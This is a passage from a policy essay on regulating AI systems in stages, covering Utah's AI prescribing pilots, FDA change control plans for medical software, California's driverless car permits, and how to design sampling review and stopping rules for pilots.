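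In Utah, the Office's conditions for pilots of this kind include at least 95 per cent agreement between the AI and physicians. An AI that disagreed with physicians in five of 100 cases would meet that threshold, but its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10 per cent.

The software must also not have missed a single "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that obliges it to refuse treatment or pass the patient to a clinician. A clean record may be weak evidence, though, if few patients have such a condition. If 1 patient in 20 has one, the first 100 patients would include about five, and software that misses 45 per cent of hard stops would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all five. The Office expects this record over "hundreds of cases", so 100 patients would presumably not be enough, but even 500 would include only about 25 hard stops.

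Nolla's adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If all the results were correct, the error rate on similar cases would be at most 0.03 per cent, so the first 100 patients add almost nothing to the number of cases tested. They are useful because they can reveal problems that stored cases can't, such as patients who take blurred photographs or don't mention that they are pregnant.

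A pilot of 100 cases may be reasonable for acne, because a patient can stop using an unsuitable cream and the AI cannot prescribe pills or treat anyone under 18. That would be far too few cases for a medicine that can cause a fatal heart rhythm.

### Plans for changes to medical software

Utah's stages control how widely a company may use a system. American device law has a related arrangement for changing one, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and it has three main parts:

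1. the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the software for a new camera;
2. the data, tests and pass marks it will use for each change;
3. the risks of the changes and how the tests address them.

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any other significant change needs the usual review.

Suppose that a retrained version of a program for detecting eye disease can go into service if it finds at least 87 per cent of cases in a fixed set of test images. The manufacturer runs the test and decides for itself whether the new version has passed. The FDA can inspect the records, and it can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

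A fixed pass mark prevents each version from being slightly worse than the last, but a manufacturer can still pass by trying repeatedly. If it tests 20 inadequate versions and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images for each attempt.

### California's permits for driverless cars

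California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which allows the public to use the cars. A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

The DMV can suspend a permit if the cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public or if the company has misrepresented their safety. On 24 October 2023, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension returned it to an earlier stage.

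The regulator can also narrow a permission without ending it, for example by using its 2026 power to limit fleet size. When the DMV barred driverless Waymos from freeways in November, the company could continue on ordinary streets, where it had a long record. The evidence had turned out to be weak for freeways, so this restriction was close to what Tate and colleagues proposed for the drone.

### The costs of learning in service

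Introducing a system in stages reduces the harm a bad one can do. Suppose medical software makes a serious mistake with 1 patient in 100. If 10,000 people use it at once, it makes about 100 such mistakes. In a pilot like Nolla's, it makes about one in the first 100 patients, which the physician will probably catch. It makes about four in the next 400, and these reach patients before anyone reviews them. If the regulator then stops the pilot, those four patients have borne a risk mostly for the benefit of others.

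Patients in Utah learn that they are dealing with an AI and can ask for a physician, but pedestrians can't choose whether to share the streets with driverless cars. That is a reason to require more evidence before a driverless car's first public trip than before an AI's first acne prescription.

A pilot of this size will usually miss rare harms. If an error injures 1 patient in 10,000, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of the first 500 patients will be injured. If the same software then treated a million patients a year, it would injure about 100 of them each year.

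Reviewers may also start approving by habit, which can make the software look better. If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, careful physicians who catch 90 per cent of its errors will agree with it 98.2 per cent of the time. If they tire and catch only 40 per cent of its errors, agreement rises to 99.2 per cent. The software would then pass a 99 per cent threshold like Legion's because the physicians had become worse at checking it.

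Utah requires two physicians to review each acne case, which helps only if they don't both defer to the software. A regulator could have one of them decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could plant known errors, as with the reviewers of safety cases. Neither method helps if the AI fails to ask an important question and the reviewers have only the information it gathered, as Doctronic's did. To catch such omissions, a physician would need to interview some patients separately.

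Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Reviewing every case indefinitely would remove much of the reason for using the software, but a regulator can choose a better sample. Suppose a service handles 1,000 renewals a week and makes one serious error among them. Reviewing a random 10 per cent would find an error about once every ten weeks. If 80 per cent of serious errors involve the 10 per cent of patients who take the most medicines, reviewing those patients' renewals instead would find eight times as many errors with the same effort.

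Software updates weaken the evidence from earlier stages. Doctronic proposes using clinical outcomes to improve its AI during the pilot, but it measures the phases by the number of patients treated, regardless of software version. A company could replace the software after the 249th patient and still complete the first phase with the 250th. For a prescribing service, the retesting that Tate and colleagues wanted could mean rerunning every past case on which physicians had disagreed with the AI, and temporarily returning to full review after a major update.

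Defenders of staged approval can reply that testing beforehand would not remove these problems. A laboratory study can also miss a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000, the experts in it can become careless, and an update to the system can make its results obsolete. However long the testing lasts, some patient will be the first to use the system, just as every new doctor has a first patient.

The reply is right that supervised use is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify skipping tests that put nobody at risk. A developer can use simulated patients to find out whether software recognises a dangerous combination of medicines. Waiting to discover the same weakness during a real patient's treatment could injure the patient and would teach the developer very little more.

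### What a stopping rule should contain

Since some faults will appear only in service, the regulator should decide before the launch what would make it stop. Suppose that it would accept serious errors in 1 case in 1,000 but not in 1 in 100, and that it will review 500 cases. It might stop the service after one error, or wait for a second or third:

| Stop after | Chance of stopping the acceptable system | Chance of stopping the unacceptable system |
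|---|---|---|
| 1 serious error | 39% | 99% |
| 2 serious errors | 9% | 96% |
| 3 serious errors | 1.4% | 88% |

Stopping at the second error looks sensible here. A regulator that waits for the third will rarely stop a good system by mistake, but it will let about one bad system in eight continue. If an error could kill someone, the regulator should pause the system at the first one and investigate, even though this will sometimes interrupt a system that was not at fault.

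A sound rule would specify:

1. which events count, and who decides whether one has occurred;
2. how many events stop the service, with separate limits for rare but severe harms and for groups such as pregnant patients;
3. how many people may use each version of the software before the next review;
4. who has the power to stop it, and how quickly they must act;
5. what happens to existing users, such as patients who are waiting for a renewal;
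6. what evidence the company needs before it can restart.

Someone other than the company should also track the machine's performance. Utah's Office audits the key figures it receives, and the UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to report on performance after approval. Drug trials often go further, with an independent committee that reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend ending the trial.

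Independence matters in Utah because the Office's objectives include both protecting the public and fostering innovation. Its staff may be reluctant to end a pilot they helped design. They would find it harder to avoid doing so if a limit were set in advance, or if the medical board could pause a pilot until someone outside the Office had examined the evidence.

The rule should also cover a pilot that produces too little evidence to justify either expanding or stopping it. Utah's agreements expire after at most 12 months unless the Office extends them. The Office should extend an agreement only if the company has treated enough patients, and reviewers have checked enough of the results, to answer the questions the pilot was meant to settle.
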